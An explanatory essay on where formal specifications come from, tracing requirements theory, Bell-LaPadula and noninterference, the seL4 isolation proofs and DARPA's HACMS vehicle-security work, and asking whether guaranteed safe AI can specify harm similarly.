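# Where defense verification programs got their formal specifications, and whether provable AI safety can do the same

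## What a formal specification is and which defense programs needed one

A formal specification is a statement, in a mathematical language, of what a system must or must not do. Formal verification is the practice of proving that a system meets its specification, usually with a program that checks each step of the proof. Engineers have used it on operating-system kernels, compilers and flight-control software, where testing covers only a small share of possible situations. Since 2012 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the United States Department of Defense, has run several programs to bring formal verification to military vehicles and their software. More recently, a group of AI researchers has proposed using the same kind of proof to guarantee that AI systems do not harm people. In both cases someone has to write the specification first, and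 the proof establishes only that the system meets it.

### A lift door

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) used a lift controller to explain his account of software requirements. A small variant of his example, in which the door must never open while the car is moving, is enough to introduce the terms.

The controller is a computer with few connections to the rest of the lift. It can switch the motor on and off, and it can send the door a signal to open. It has no instrument that measures whether the car is moving, and the state of the motor is a poor substitute, since in Jackson's lift a rising car travels a further 8 inches after the motor goes off. Four statements bridge the gap (the times are made up for illustration):

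- Requirement, R: whenever the door is open, the car is at rest.
- Specification, S: whenever the open signal is on, the motor has been off for at least the last two seconds.
- Environment assumption, E1: whenever the motor has been off for at least the last two seconds, the car is at rest.
- Environment assumption, E2: the door is open only while the open signal is on.

In symbols, R is ∀t ¬(DoorOpen(t) ∧ Moving(t)), and the other three can be written in the same notation. An environment assumption is a condition on the world outside the system that a proof relies on but does not establish. The controller cannot make E1 or E2 true. They are claims about the brake and the door, and the programmer has to get them from somebody who knows brakes and doors.

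The system model is a mathematical description of the controller. It gives the states the controller can be in (motor on or off, signal on or off, the reading of a timer) and the steps that take it from one state to another. Verifying the controller means proving that no sequence of steps in the model breaks S. The model has so few states that a program can check them all. The remaining step is to show that S, together with E1 and E2, implies R. If the door is open, then the open signal is on (by E2), so the motor has been off for at least two seconds (by S), and therefore the car is at rest (by E1).

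### Zave and Jackson's relation

That last argument is an instance of a general relation that Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out in the 1990s. Jackson writes it as

E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows by logic from the environment assumptions and the specification together. Zave traces the mature version to the pair's paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" of January 1997. The letters vary between authors. The 1997 paper's term for E is domain knowledge, as University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary, records, so *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) has K, S ⊢ R.

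Jackson deliberately uses the turnstile symbol, which means entailment, rather than ordinary implication. An implication, "if E and S hold then R holds", would be another claim about lifts, and somebody would have to find out whether it was true. Checking an entailment requires no further knowledge of lifts, because E already states everything the argument assumes about the world. A lift engineer can dispute those assumptions there.

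"Specification" has a narrower meaning in this relation than in ordinary speech. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) count a requirement as a specification only if it obeys three rules. It may mention only things that the machine shares with its environment, such as signals and sensor readings. It may constrain only what the machine controls. It may refer only to the past. S obeys all three rules. R breaks the first, because the controller cannot detect the car's motion or the door's position.

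Jackson and Zave's example was a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The customer wants entries never to exceed payments. The controlling computer can detect a coin or a push on the barrier, and it can lock the barrier, but it cannot detect when a visitor has gone in or make anyone pay. To show that locking the barrier could meet the requirement, Jackson and Zave needed two facts about the mechanism that the requirement does not state: nobody enters without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push it while it is locked.

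Sometimes no such facts exist, and then no specification can satisfy the requirement, even if the requirement is completely formal. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This is easy to state in logic, but a controller can't do it with conventional equipment because it can't detect which passenger pressed which button. The remedy is to change the environment, for instance by adding sensors, before anyone writes software.

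### How a correct proof leaves the requirement unmet

The lift proof above is valid, but the lift is dangerous because E2 is false of real doors, which take time to close. Suppose the door needs three seconds, and the controller turns off the open signal and switches on the motor an instant later. S allows this because it restricts the motor only while the signal is on. In Jackson's lift, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor coming on, so it moves off with the door nearly wide open, and R fails even though the software meets S.

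The first step in the repair is to weaken E2 to "the door is open only if the open signal was on at some point in the last three seconds." The old S no longer implies R under this assumption, and the failed proof shows that the specification needs a second clause: the motor is on only if the open signal has been off for at least the last three seconds. With that clause, the proof works again. It would fail again if a worn brake let the car drift, because E1 would then be false.

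A different design would need different assumptions. Burkin (2023), in *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering*, retells a textbook case in which train doors must stay closed while the train moves. The software keeps its door output at "closed" whenever the measured speed is non-zero. This design needs no timer, but it relies on a speed sensor that reports a non-zero value exactly when the train is moving, and on door actuators that carry out the command. Which design's assumptions are safer to rely on is an engineering question.

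Proofs can also go wrong when a symbol doesn't match the thing it is meant to stand for. Jackson's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, to which a misleading panel light contributed. The light was supposed to show whether a certain valve was shut, but it actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve, and it indicated "shut" while the valve was open. As a precaution, Jackson writes a "designation" for every basic term, which is an informal rule for recognizing the thing in the world, and he chooses as basic terms only things that people can recognize reliably. He thinks this is much easier at the edge of the machine, where there is no doubt whether somebody hit a key on a keyboard, than beyond it, where there may be plenty of doubt whether one car hit another.

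The system model can also contain errors. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, stress-tested C compilers with randomly generated programs. He reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler that comes with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The CompCert bugs were in a front end that the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware. In the part that the proof did cover, about six years of processor time turned up none of the errors he had found in every other compiler. Verification therefore seems to provide very strong evidence, but only within the boundary of the model.

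For a learned component (a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behavior comes from training rather than written rules), both terms on the left of the relation get weaker. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Failure to Alignment* that S is often underspecified and that the environment assumptions are mostly implicit in the training data. They tested a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians it detects with a trained model. By systematically varying the pedestrians and the weather, they found failures with small children, with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. They count some of these failures as breaches of the requirement, but treat those in extreme fog as a sign that nobody had stated the limits within which the car was meant to work.

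### Verification and validation

Verification shows that a system meets its specification, while validation shows that the specification captures what people wanted. No proof can validate a specification, because what people wanted is not a formula. For example, a lift controller that never opens the door satisfies R, and so does one that stops the car between two floors and opens the door onto the shaft. Both would pass verification against R, but a building owner would reject them because people also need to get out at a floor.

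*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) divides the chain into finer steps, from the actual need, to the requirement that stands in for it, to the specification of the system, to the specifications of its software components. Conformance to a specification concerns only the machine, while fitness for purpose also depends on the need. The paper locates the difficulty in translating a requirement about the world into a specification of the machine, which takes an understanding of both. People are also bad at writing down everything they require, and they leave much of what they know about the world out of the document. Assumptions about the environment need the same treatment as requirements, and Jackson advises studying the environment and going through its description with people who know it.

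Some specifications are harder to validate simply because they are longer. Fisher and colleagues compare CompCert, a verified compiler, with seL4, a verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can reach which memory and devices). One sentence can say that a correct compiler produces code that behaves as the source program does, but nobody has a one-sentence account of a correct microkernel. Fisher and colleagues suggest this as one reason why seL4 took about 13 person-years and CompCert took three, though they add that a compiler, unlike a microkernel, also splits into passes that people can verify one at a time.

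### The defense programs

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) ran from 2012 to about 2017, in three 18-month phases. It aimed to keep the kinds of bugs that remote attackers exploit out of the software for quadcopters, helicopters and cars. Fisher and colleagues write that its threat model assumed attackers who know the design and all the source code but cannot touch the vehicle, and hardware that works correctly. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* says formal methods turned practical with a HACMS demonstration in 2016, and mentions follow-on programs for legacy code, software certification and ordinary development tools.

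Assured Autonomy began in about 2018 and dealt with vehicles that contain learned components. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* explains that the program was needed because existing safety standards were mostly written for systems with a human operator and assume that a system stops learning once it is in service. The program's goal was for engineers to establish assurance provisionally at design time and then keep checking it in operation.

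CASE (Cyber Assured Systems Engineering) also dates from about 2018. It aimed to give engineers tools to design embedded systems that resist cyberattack from the start, including tools that derive the security requirements. ARCOS (Automated Rapid Certification of Software) followed in about 2019 and aimed to automate the evaluation of the evidence certifiers use to decide whether software is acceptable.

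PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) is the newest of the five. DARPA announced it in March 2023 (DARPA, 2023), and DARPA's *PROVERS* describes a 42-month program to let software developers without training in formal methods use them in their normal work. Cofer, who leads a team at Collins Aerospace, lists adoption by the defense industry among its objectives in *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (2024). The tools are meant to show that software meets "specified assurance requirements", which implies that someone has already specified them.

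| Program | Main source of its specifications | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| HACMS | Known classes of software attack, and a security policy on which parts of a vehicle may affect which | The vehicle drops every message that fails authentication |
| Assured Autonomy | Limits on the physical state of a vehicle, worked out from its dynamics | The vehicle stays within a safe set of positions and speeds |
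| CASE | Analysis of cyber threats against a model of the system's architecture | Only checked messages reach a critical component |
| ARCOS | Certification standards and the requirements documents that they call for | Every requirement traces to code and to evidence |
| PROVERS | Requirements that defense contractors already hold for their products | A given component meets its stated requirements after each change |

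DARPA's pages on Assured Autonomy and PROVERS describe the programs' aims but not where their specifications come from. Except for the HACMS entry, the middle column is inferred from each program's aims.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the lift example, the world model corresponds to E1 and E2. The safety specification, despite its name, often corresponds to R, because it concerns outcomes in the world rather than signals at the edge of a machine. Dalrymple and colleagues say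 that writing safety specifications is routine for automated controllers, but they expect it to get harder as AI systems work in more open-ended settings, where the statement to be proved may be that no human comes to harm, and where harm has been defined only in theoretical proposals.

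## Deriving isolation properties from a security policy

Although there is no accepted formal definition of harm, armed forces have long had written rules on who may read a classified document. These rules are security policies, which set out what information may pass between which parties. In the 1970s, computer scientists began turning such policies into isolation properties, which specify that one part of a system cannot affect or observe another except through permitted channels.

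Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, divide security verification into four stages: finding out what security a particular community needs, writing those needs as a formal requirement, modeling the system the community uses, and proving that the model satisfies the requirement. Only the proof is purely mathematical. They complain that most work on computer security ignored the social setting of the systems, even though organizations differ in what they need to protect.

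### The Bell-LaPadula model

The best-known mathematical form of the classification rules comes from Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*. They worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the United States government. Fourteen years later, McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, called their model the most widely accepted basis for verifying the security of systems.

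The model divides a computer into subjects (users and programs) and objects (files). Every object has a classification, such as Unclassified or Secret. Every subject has a clearance, and also a current level, no higher than the clearance, at which it is working. A state of the system records these levels, a table of permissions, and the accesses open at that moment. Each access is a triple (s, o, x), in which subject s has object o open in mode x. A state is secure if every open access meets three conditions:

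- Simple security: if x is read or write, then clearance(s) ≥ classification(o).
- The *-property (pronounced "star property"): level(s) ≥ classification(o) if x is read, level(s) = classification(o) if x is write, and level(s) ≤ classification(o) if x is append.
- Discretionary security: the table allows s to use mode x on o.

Simple security is the familiar rule for paper documents. The *-property addresses a danger peculiar to computers, where a program can copy whatever it reads. If an officer with a Secret clearance runs a game that contains hidden code, the game could read the officer's Secret files and write them into an Unclassified one. The *-property prevents this by forbidding any program to have a Secret file open for reading and an Unclassified file open for writing at the same time.

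Bell and LaPadula also stated a "Basic Security Theorem", by which a system that starts in a secure state stays secure if no step opens an access that breaks the conditions and every step closes any access that has come to break them. Some people took this theorem as a reason to trust systems built on the model. In 1985, McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory showed in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* that the theorem did not justify that trust. He reversed the *-property, so that subjects could write to files at or below their own level. Anyone could then copy secrets into an unclassified file (his example was the *Washington Post*). The same theorem could be proved for the reversed model in the same way, because the proof requires only a sequence of states that supports induction, whatever "secure" means.

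### System Z

McLean then looked for a system that satisfied the original conditions but was plainly insecure. He presented one, System Z, in an electronic forum in June 1986 and published it the next year. System Z starts in a secure state, and its only operation is granting requests for access. Whenever a subject requests any access to any object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest security level, records the permission in the table, and opens the access.

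Suppose Bob, whose clearance is Unclassified, asks to read a Secret file. System Z reclassifies the file as Unclassified and adds Bob's permission to the table. Simple security and the *-property hold because Bob and the file are now at the same level, and discretionary security holds because the table contains his permission. The same reasoning applies to every request, so by induction every state that System Z can reach is secure in the model's sense. The proof is valid even though System Z lets Bob read secret information.

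This is a failure of validation. Bell and LaPadula's conditions compare the levels recorded in a state, while the people who wrote the classification rules cared about what Bob could find out. The levels indicate what he could find out only if nobody has changed them improperly, and no condition on a single state can express that requirement. McLean concluded that no adequate definition of a secure system can rest on secure states alone. The mistake mattered in practice because the Department of Defense's 1983 evaluation criteria all but required a model of this type for formal design verification, and described the *-property as sufficient to stop hidden code from compromising information.

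Some readers replied that the model included an unwritten "tranquility principle", under which the level of an object in use never changes. McLean answered that the 1976 text that defined the model did not include the principle, and that one of the text's own rules, written for the Multics operating system, violated it. He also thought a system that could not change levels would be too confining to use. Others replied that the model was only a framework for describing systems, so conforming to it was never meant to show security. If so, it is hard to see why the model gave such prominence to a definition of "secure system".

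McLean's own repair restricted the steps as well as the states. A step could open an access only if all levels stayed the same, and could change a level only if it changed nothing else and no open access would break the rules afterwards. System Z fails this test because it relabels everything and opens a file in one step. But he was not satisfied with this repair either, because it would still let a system lower a file's classification whenever nobody had the file open.

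Anyone who receives a specification can test it with McLean's two methods. They can look for the worst system that satisfies it, or they can reverse its main condition and try the proof again, since a proof that works equally well for the opposite condition is no evidence for the original.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer had already proposed an isolation property, noninterference, whose definition does not mention the levels of files. It requires that one party's actions make no difference to what another party can observe. For any sequence of actions by all the parties, the second party must see the same thing when the sequence is run without the first party's actions.

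In symbols, let w be a sequence of actions from the system's initial state, let out_v(w) be what party v sees after it, and let purge_u(w) be the same sequence without the actions of u. Then u does not interfere with v if

out_v(w) = out_v(purge_u(w)) for every sequence w.

The military rule becomes a set of such statements. For any two levels, users at or above the higher one do not interfere with users at or below the lower one. Isolating a group completely takes two statements: the group does not interfere with anyone outside it, and nobody outside interferes with the group.

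System Z fails this test once its files have contents. Suppose Ann works at Secret, Bob works at Unclassified, and the policy is that Ann must not interfere with Bob. Ann writes 1 into a Secret file that held 0, and Bob asks to read it and sees 1. Without Ann's action, he would have seen 0. The policy has to name Ann and Bob or fix their levels in advance. If it referred to their current levels, System Z could satisfy the policy by lowering Ann to Unclassified.

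The definition compares two runs of the system, one of which never happened. Nobody can check it by watching a single run, and since it covers every sequence of any length, nobody can check it by trying them all. Proofs therefore use an "unwinding theorem", which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in a later paper and which replaces the claim about sequences with three conditions on single steps. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a version of it. The person doing the proof first chooses which states count as looking the same to v. The conditions are then:

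- Output consistency: if two states look the same to v, each of v's actions gives the same result in both.
- Step consistency: if two states look the same to v, they still look the same after any one action performed in both.
- Local respect: an action by a party that may not interfere with v leaves the state looking the same to v.

If all three hold, so does noninterference.

### A shared counter that leaks one bit

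One example is a kernel that runs two partitions, A and B. A partition is a group of programs together with the memory and other resources that belong to them. The policy allows no information to flow between A and B. The kernel offers one call, *new*, which creates a message buffer and returns its number. The numbers come from a single counter n, which starts at 0 and goes up by one at each call. Neither partition can read or write anything that belongs to the other.

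A can nevertheless send B a bit. To send 1, A calls *new*, and to send 0 it does nothing. B then calls *new* and looks at the number it gets. The deletion test finds the leak straight away:

- Full sequence: A calls *new*, then B calls *new*. B sees 1.
- Sequence without A's action: B calls *new*. B sees 0.

By taking turns in this way, the partitions can pass a message of any length.

The unwinding conditions show where the proof fails. Output consistency requires n to have the same value in any two states that look the same to B, because otherwise *new* would return different numbers. Local respect requires the states before and after A's call to look the same to B, but the call changes n. No definition of "looks the same" can therefore satisfy both conditions.

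The repair is to give each partition its own counter, n_A and n_B, and to treat two states as indistinguishable to B if they have the same n_B. B's result depends only on n_B, so output consistency holds. Step consistency holds because, in both states, B's call adds one to n_B and A's call does not change it. Local respect holds because A's call does not change n_B. The same argument works with A and B swapped, and the theorem then covers every possible sequence of calls.

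However, it covers them for a model in which memory never runs out. If both partitions draw from a common pool of 100 buffers, A can use up the pool, and B will learn of it from an error message. A model without the pool would not include this leak, and the proof would still be valid. The remedy, as before, is to set aside a separate pool for each partition at the start.

A Bell-LaPadula-style check would not find the counter, because it is neither a file nor a subject and so has no level. Rushby describes real leaks of this type in Bell and LaPadula's Multics rules. The tables that recorded who had access to what were not objects in the model, so the model placed no limits on information that passed through them.

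### Policies with permitted channels

Complete separation is rarely enough, since the parts of a useful system have to communicate. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts network messages. Plain messages arrive on its "Red" side. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, Crypto. The header goes through a Bypass without encryption, because network switches have to read it. The "Black" side joins the two and sends them out. If u ⇝ v means that u may pass information directly to v, then the policy is

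Red ⇝ Crypto, Red ⇝ Bypass, Crypto ⇝ Black, Bypass ⇝ Black.

There is no arrow from Red to Black. The policy is intransitive, meaning information may go from Red to Crypto and from Crypto to Black, but not directly from Red to Black.

Goguen and Meseguer's original definition can't express this. If Red's actions are removed, no message arrives and Black sees something different, so every working encryption device violates "Red does not interfere with Black". A specification that rules out all of these devices is as wrong as one that allows System Z. Adding the arrow Red ⇝ Black would make the device pass, but it would also allow a wire directly from Red to Black.

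Bell and LaPadula handled exceptions by designating certain subjects as "trusted" and exempting them from the *-property. Goguen and Meseguer thought it needlessly dangerous to let any component do as it likes, and wanted a precise policy for each trusted one. They recognized that their first definition of such a policy for cases like Red and Black was incorrect. Haigh and Young found a workable definition a few years later, and Rushby made it fully formal. This definition deletes an action by Red only if no permitted chain of later actions could have carried its effects to Black.

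A function called sources works backwards through the sequence and collects the parties that may have influenced v, directly or through others. For the empty sequence,

sources(empty, v) = {v}.

For an action a followed by a sequence w, sources(a·w, v) consists of the parties in sources(w, v), plus the party that performed a if it has an arrow to any of them. The new purge keeps a only if the party that performed it is in sources(a·w, v).

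Suppose Red submits message 1, Crypto processes it, and Red submits message 2. Working backwards from Black, we remove message 2, because Red has no arrow to Black and no component acts afterwards. We keep Crypto's step, because Crypto has an arrow to Black. We also keep message 1, because Red has an arrow to Crypto, which is now in the set. The device is secure if Black sees the same thing after the full sequence as after the sequence without message 2. This test would detect a leak through a wire without flagging ordinary encrypted traffic.

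Military classification is a special case of an information-flow policy. Rushby proved that the policies in which permitted flows are transitive are exactly those that can be written as a system of levels. He also argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was wrong, and he had a computer check the proof of his own because earlier attempts had failed. This was ten years after the original definition of noninterference. The errors in between were in how to state the property and how to reduce it to single steps, and they arose before anyone applied it to a kernel's code.

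### The seL4 theorems

A separation kernel is an operating-system kernel that isolates partitions from one another except through the channels its policy allows. Kernels built only for this purpose usually offer programs no services once the system is running. seL4, the microkernel that HACMS used on its vehicles, is a general-purpose kernel that engineers can configure as a separation kernel. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved that seL4 prevents information flows that violate the policy, building on earlier proofs of functional correctness and integrity.

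Klein and colleagues completed the proof of functional correctness in 2009. It relates the kernel's C code to an abstract specification, which describes as a state machine what every call to the kernel does. If C is the code and A is the abstract specification, then for every starting state s and every sequence of events w,

outcomes(C, s, w) ⊆ outcomes(A, s, w),

so the code can do nothing that the specification does not allow. The theorem needs no security policy and no particular arrangement of programs. It does need one of the kernel configurations that the proof covers, and seL4's developers have found defects in others, such as the multicore version. Murray and colleagues put the effort at around 25 person-years, about twice the figure that Fisher and colleagues give, perhaps because the two counts include different parts of the work.

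Functional correctness alone does not guarantee isolation. If the abstract specification contained a shared counter that leaked information, correct code would leak it too. Someone still has to prove that the specification enforces the security policy.

In 2011, Sewell and colleagues derived integrity, the isolation property that data cannot change without permission, from a security policy for seL4. Permissions in seL4 are capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each give certain rights over an object. The policy is a graph whose nodes are the parties and whose arrows are types of authority, such as Read or Write. The person applying the theorem must also assign every object and memory location to a party. If the graph includes all the authority that exists at the start, and no party can hand capabilities to another, then no party ever gains authority beyond the graph, and parties make only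 the changes the graph permits. For example, if party 2 may only read from party 1, nothing party 2 does can alter party 1.

Murray and colleagues used this graph to compute the permitted flows of information. For each party, they listed everything it can learn about directly. Party 1 may send information to party 2 if party 1 has authority to affect anything on party 2's list. If party 2 has read access to party 1, the result is an arrow from 1 to 2 and none back. The scheduler, which decides whose turn it is to run, may affect every party, but none may affect it. If they could, it would be a channel from every party to every other.

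Murray and colleagues proved that all executions satisfy nonleakage, a relative of intransitive noninterference. If two reachable states agree on partition B, on the scheduler, and on every partition that may pass information to B within the next n steps, then B must be the same in both after n steps. A secret held by any other partition therefore makes no difference to B. The proof compares states instead of deleting actions because seL4 runs the partitions in a fixed, public rotation. This rotation always reveals to B how many turns another partition has had, and a deletion test would count that public fact as a leak.

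Murray and colleagues proved the theorem for the 4,970-line abstract specification and used functional correctness to transfer it to 8,830 lines of C, so nobody had to reason about information flow in the C code directly. The transfer can fail if the specification leaves a choice open, because the code may then make that choice on the basis of a secret. For example, if a specification requires only that *new* return a number the caller isn't already using, code with a shared counter and code with separate counters both satisfy it, but only the separate counters prevent the leak. Murray and colleagues found several places where the kernel made choices that users could see, based on details of memory that the specification left out. They had to add these details to the specification and repair the earlier proofs, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

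The information-flow theorem also places more requirements on the system's configuration than the integrity theorem does. When seL4 starts, an initial program with complete authority creates the partitions and the channels between them, then destroys itself. The guarantee holds from the state this program leaves behind, and each requirement on that state or on the kernel prevents a particular leak.

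| Requirement | Leak that it closes |
|---|---|
| Partitions run in a fixed rotation | How busy one partition is could affect when another runs |
| The timer is the only source of interrupts, and programs check their devices themselves | The kernel does not separate one partition's interrupts from another's |
| No partition can pass capabilities to another | A partition could gain more authority than the policy gives it |
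| One-way channels use shared memory or messages for which the sender does not wait | Waiting for the receiver would tell the sender something about it |
| A spare copy of every capability that crosses a boundary sits where no partition can reach it | Deleting a capability could reveal whether another partition still holds one for the same object |

Deletion can leak information in seL4 because the kernel destroys an object when the last capability to it disappears. The number of capabilities acts as a shared counter, so what happens when B deletes its capability depends on how many others still have one. According to Murray and colleagues, nobody had explicitly considered this channel before, and it surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The spare copies prevent the leak by ensuring that B's capability is never the last. Here, attempting the proof improved the specification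 by exposing a condition that nobody had written down. Apart from one minor change, the only new code the kernel needed was the partition scheduler.

*From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) reports about 150,000 lines of proof for functional correctness, 10,149 for integrity and 27,756 for information flow. Stating and proving the security properties therefore took far less work than showing that the code met its specification.

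The seL4 project's current claims differ between processors and configurations. Confidentiality (nobody can learn data without permission) holds between seL4's scheduler domains but not between arbitrary threads within a domain. For some configurations, developers can describe the capabilities in a special language, and a verified program sets up the system to match. The project reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, and no integrity defects since the integrity proof was finished. It has found small defects in every class of unverified material that the proofs rely on, such as boot code and assumptions about hardware. This is the developers' own account of their product, but it fits the pattern Regehr found with CompCert.

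### Why the properties can ignore content

None of these definitions describes what the programs do. They quantify over all of a party's possible actions, so Murray and colleagues can assume that every program running after start-up is malicious, knows the kernel's code and cooperates with the others. McLean adds in *Security Models and Information Flow* that a model of this kind has to count the programs themselves among the system's inputs to treat causes properly, but this still doesn't require anyone to say what a program is for.

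The definitions also depend only on whether two outputs, or two states, are equal, so the kernel's developers don't have to know what a file contains. They need a list of parties, a list of permitted flows, and an assignment of memory and devices to the parties. A system's owner can supply these in terms that already have a meaning inside the machine, and the theorem stays the same when the application changes. This makes the specification unusually convenient, and is one reason the same kernel proof can serve many different products.

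It also means that leaking one bit, even a useless one, violates the property as much as leaking a whole archive. More importantly, the property doesn't restrict what passes along a permitted channel. Rushby notes that specifying what Crypto and the Bypass must do is a separate problem. A Crypto that forwards every message unencrypted satisfies his policy, and so does a Bypass that hides the message body in the header. Integrity has the same gap, since a program with permission to write to a file may fill it with nonsense.

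Some threats fall outside the definitions. Goguen and Meseguer excluded people who log in as somebody else, hardware faults, and secrets that a user works out by combining facts he is allowed to know. The seL4 theorems do not cover timing channels, and they depend on assumptions about hardware and devices.

An isolation property can guarantee that a compromised camera program on a vehicle never alters the flight controller's memory. But the flight controller has permission to command the motors, and a command that flies the vehicle into a hillside violates neither integrity nor noninterference. To rule out such a command, someone has to specify what the commands mean and which are acceptable.

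## Choosing what to prove about a whole vehicle

When engineers on HACMS, DARPA's program for protecting vehicles against cyberattack, chose which properties of a whole vehicle to prove, they mostly avoided specifying which flight commands are acceptable. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes the work of the program's air team, which assumed that an authorized user may give any order, including one that crashes the aircraft. The team thought it a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military drone. Under this assumption, they had to define what made a command genuine, but not what made it good.

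The air team worked on a small quadcopter, whose code every researcher on the program could study, and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

### From the threat model to requirements

The threat model came first. It assumed correct hardware and a remote attacker who knows all the code but cannot touch the vehicle. Fisher and colleagues explain that the program concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can launch them against many vehicles at once, while physical attacks on that scale take far more resources. The program assumed correct hardware to keep its own size manageable.

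A Red Team of professional testers then spent six weeks attacking the unmodified vehicles. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the vehicle themselves. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer had worried more about ensuring that someone could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out. The testers broke into the Little Bird within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory faults involving third-party components. Draper Laboratory led the Red Team. According to its final report, *The Fracture Project* (2017), the program ruled some of these vulnerabilities out of scope, and the rest guided the developers' work.

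Cofer and colleagues derived their requirements both top-down and bottom-up. In the top-down approach, they took known attacks from a public catalogue, identified general principles that would stop them, such as identifying users and securing communications, and turned those principles into requirements on the vehicle. One requirement was that the vehicle executes only well-formed commands from the ground station. In the bottom-up approach, they took a public list of common software weaknesses, such as writing past the end of a buffer, and set out to eliminate the ones that many attacks rely on.

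The team also had to assume that an attacker could always jam the radio link or flood the receiver with messages, because nobody can keep an attacker off the radio spectrum. They therefore could not promise that a vehicle would receive its commands. They could require it to reject unauthorized commands, to carry out authorized ones promptly when no such attack is under way, and to switch to a planned behavior when the link fails.

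### Three properties of the quadcopter

By the end of the first phase, the air team had proved three properties of the quadcopter's software as a whole:

- Memory safety: no program reads or writes memory outside the areas it is entitled to use.
- Rejection: the vehicle drops every message that is malformed or not authenticated.
- Liveness: the motor controller eventually acts on every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the vehicle.

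Memory safety isn't specific to vehicles, so language designers can define it once for every program. The team rewrote the flight-control software in Ivory, a language that prevents most memory errors by leaving out features such as pointer arithmetic.

The other two properties concern messages. Let Valid(m) mean that message m is authenticated and well formed, let Arrives(m, t) mean that it reaches the vehicle at time t, and let Acts(m, t) mean that the vehicle acts on it at time t. In simplified form, rejection is

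∀m ∀t (Acts(m, t) → Valid(m))

and liveness is

∀m ∀t (Arrives(m, t) ∧ Valid(m) → ∃t′ ≥ t Acts(m, t′)).

The vehicle needs both. A quadcopter that ignores every message satisfies rejection, and one that acts on every message satisfies liveness.

Jamming falls outside the liveness property because the formula begins when a message arrives. If it began when the operator sent the message, no software could satisfy it, since a jammed message never reaches the software. Jackson's lift controller has the same difficulty because it can't tell which passenger pressed which button. An operator who wants the vehicle to respond to every message sent also needs the environment assumption that every message arrives, and a jammer makes that assumption false.

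The formula also sets no deadline, so a vehicle that acts on a "stop" command an hour late satisfies it. Much depends on the definition of Valid. Draper Laboratory reports that its team found a replay attack on an early version of the quadcopter's communication software. In a replay attack, somebody records a genuine message and sends it again later. If Valid(m) checks only that the sender had the right key, the copy counts as valid, and the liveness property requires the vehicle to act on it. The definition has to exclude old messages, for instance by requiring each message to carry a number that never repeats.

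### The Little Bird's permissions

Some of the Little Bird's properties came from an existing NATO standard, STANAG 4586, which the helicopter implements. The standard lets any compliant ground station control any compliant drone, and it defines levels of control so that one station may steer the camera while another sets the route. Cofer and colleagues proved that the vehicle does not act on a message from a station whose level is too low. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the air team's final report, lists more specific guarantees, such as that the current level is 4 whenever the vehicle's input component receives a navigation command. Another guarantee requires the vehicle to accept an authorization message within a stated time, whereas the quadcopter's liveness property sets no time limit.

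Both vehicles have a mission computer, which talks to the ground and runs extras such as the camera, and a flight computer, which does the flying. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, give four properties for the mission computer:

- It sends only correctly authenticated ground commands to the flight computer.
- It never leaks cryptographic keys.
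- It sends the flight computer no additional messages.
- Untrusted software on board cannot influence how the vehicle flies.

The team could establish these mainly by arranging the components. On the quadcopter, every message to the flight computer has to pass through one cryptographic component, and the camera software runs inside a separate Linux partition. seL4 guarantees that no other route exists, so the team only has to check that the cryptographic component works correctly. Nobody has to specify what the camera software does. The Little Bird's flight computer had to run VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such proofs, because of its hardware. The team judged this acceptable because the mission computer stands between the flight computer and the outside world.

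Klein and colleagues say that this method works only for properties that the arrangement of components can enforce, and that it helps less when a property depends on more or larger trusted components. They had proofs about the kernel and its configuration, but the argument connecting those proofs to the security of the whole vehicle was still informal.

### The geofence

In phase 3, HACMS added a property about where the vehicle goes, enforced by a geofence, a monitor that overrides the rest of the software to keep the vehicle inside a defined area. The threats had also grown to include a disloyal maintenance worker who loads malicious software and a camera delivered with malicious software already installed. Both involve physical access, which the original threat model excluded. A geofence suits these threats because it limits where the vehicle can go regardless of how the malicious software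 got in.

A geofence requirement can be written briefly as Position(t) ∈ Zone at every time t. But it concerns the physical world, so proving it requires facts about how the vehicle moves and how it determines its position. Draper Laboratory reports that its testers made one of the air vehicles violate its geofence. It counts this as a weakness of specification because the formal statement did not match the property people had in mind. The details are in a separate assessment.

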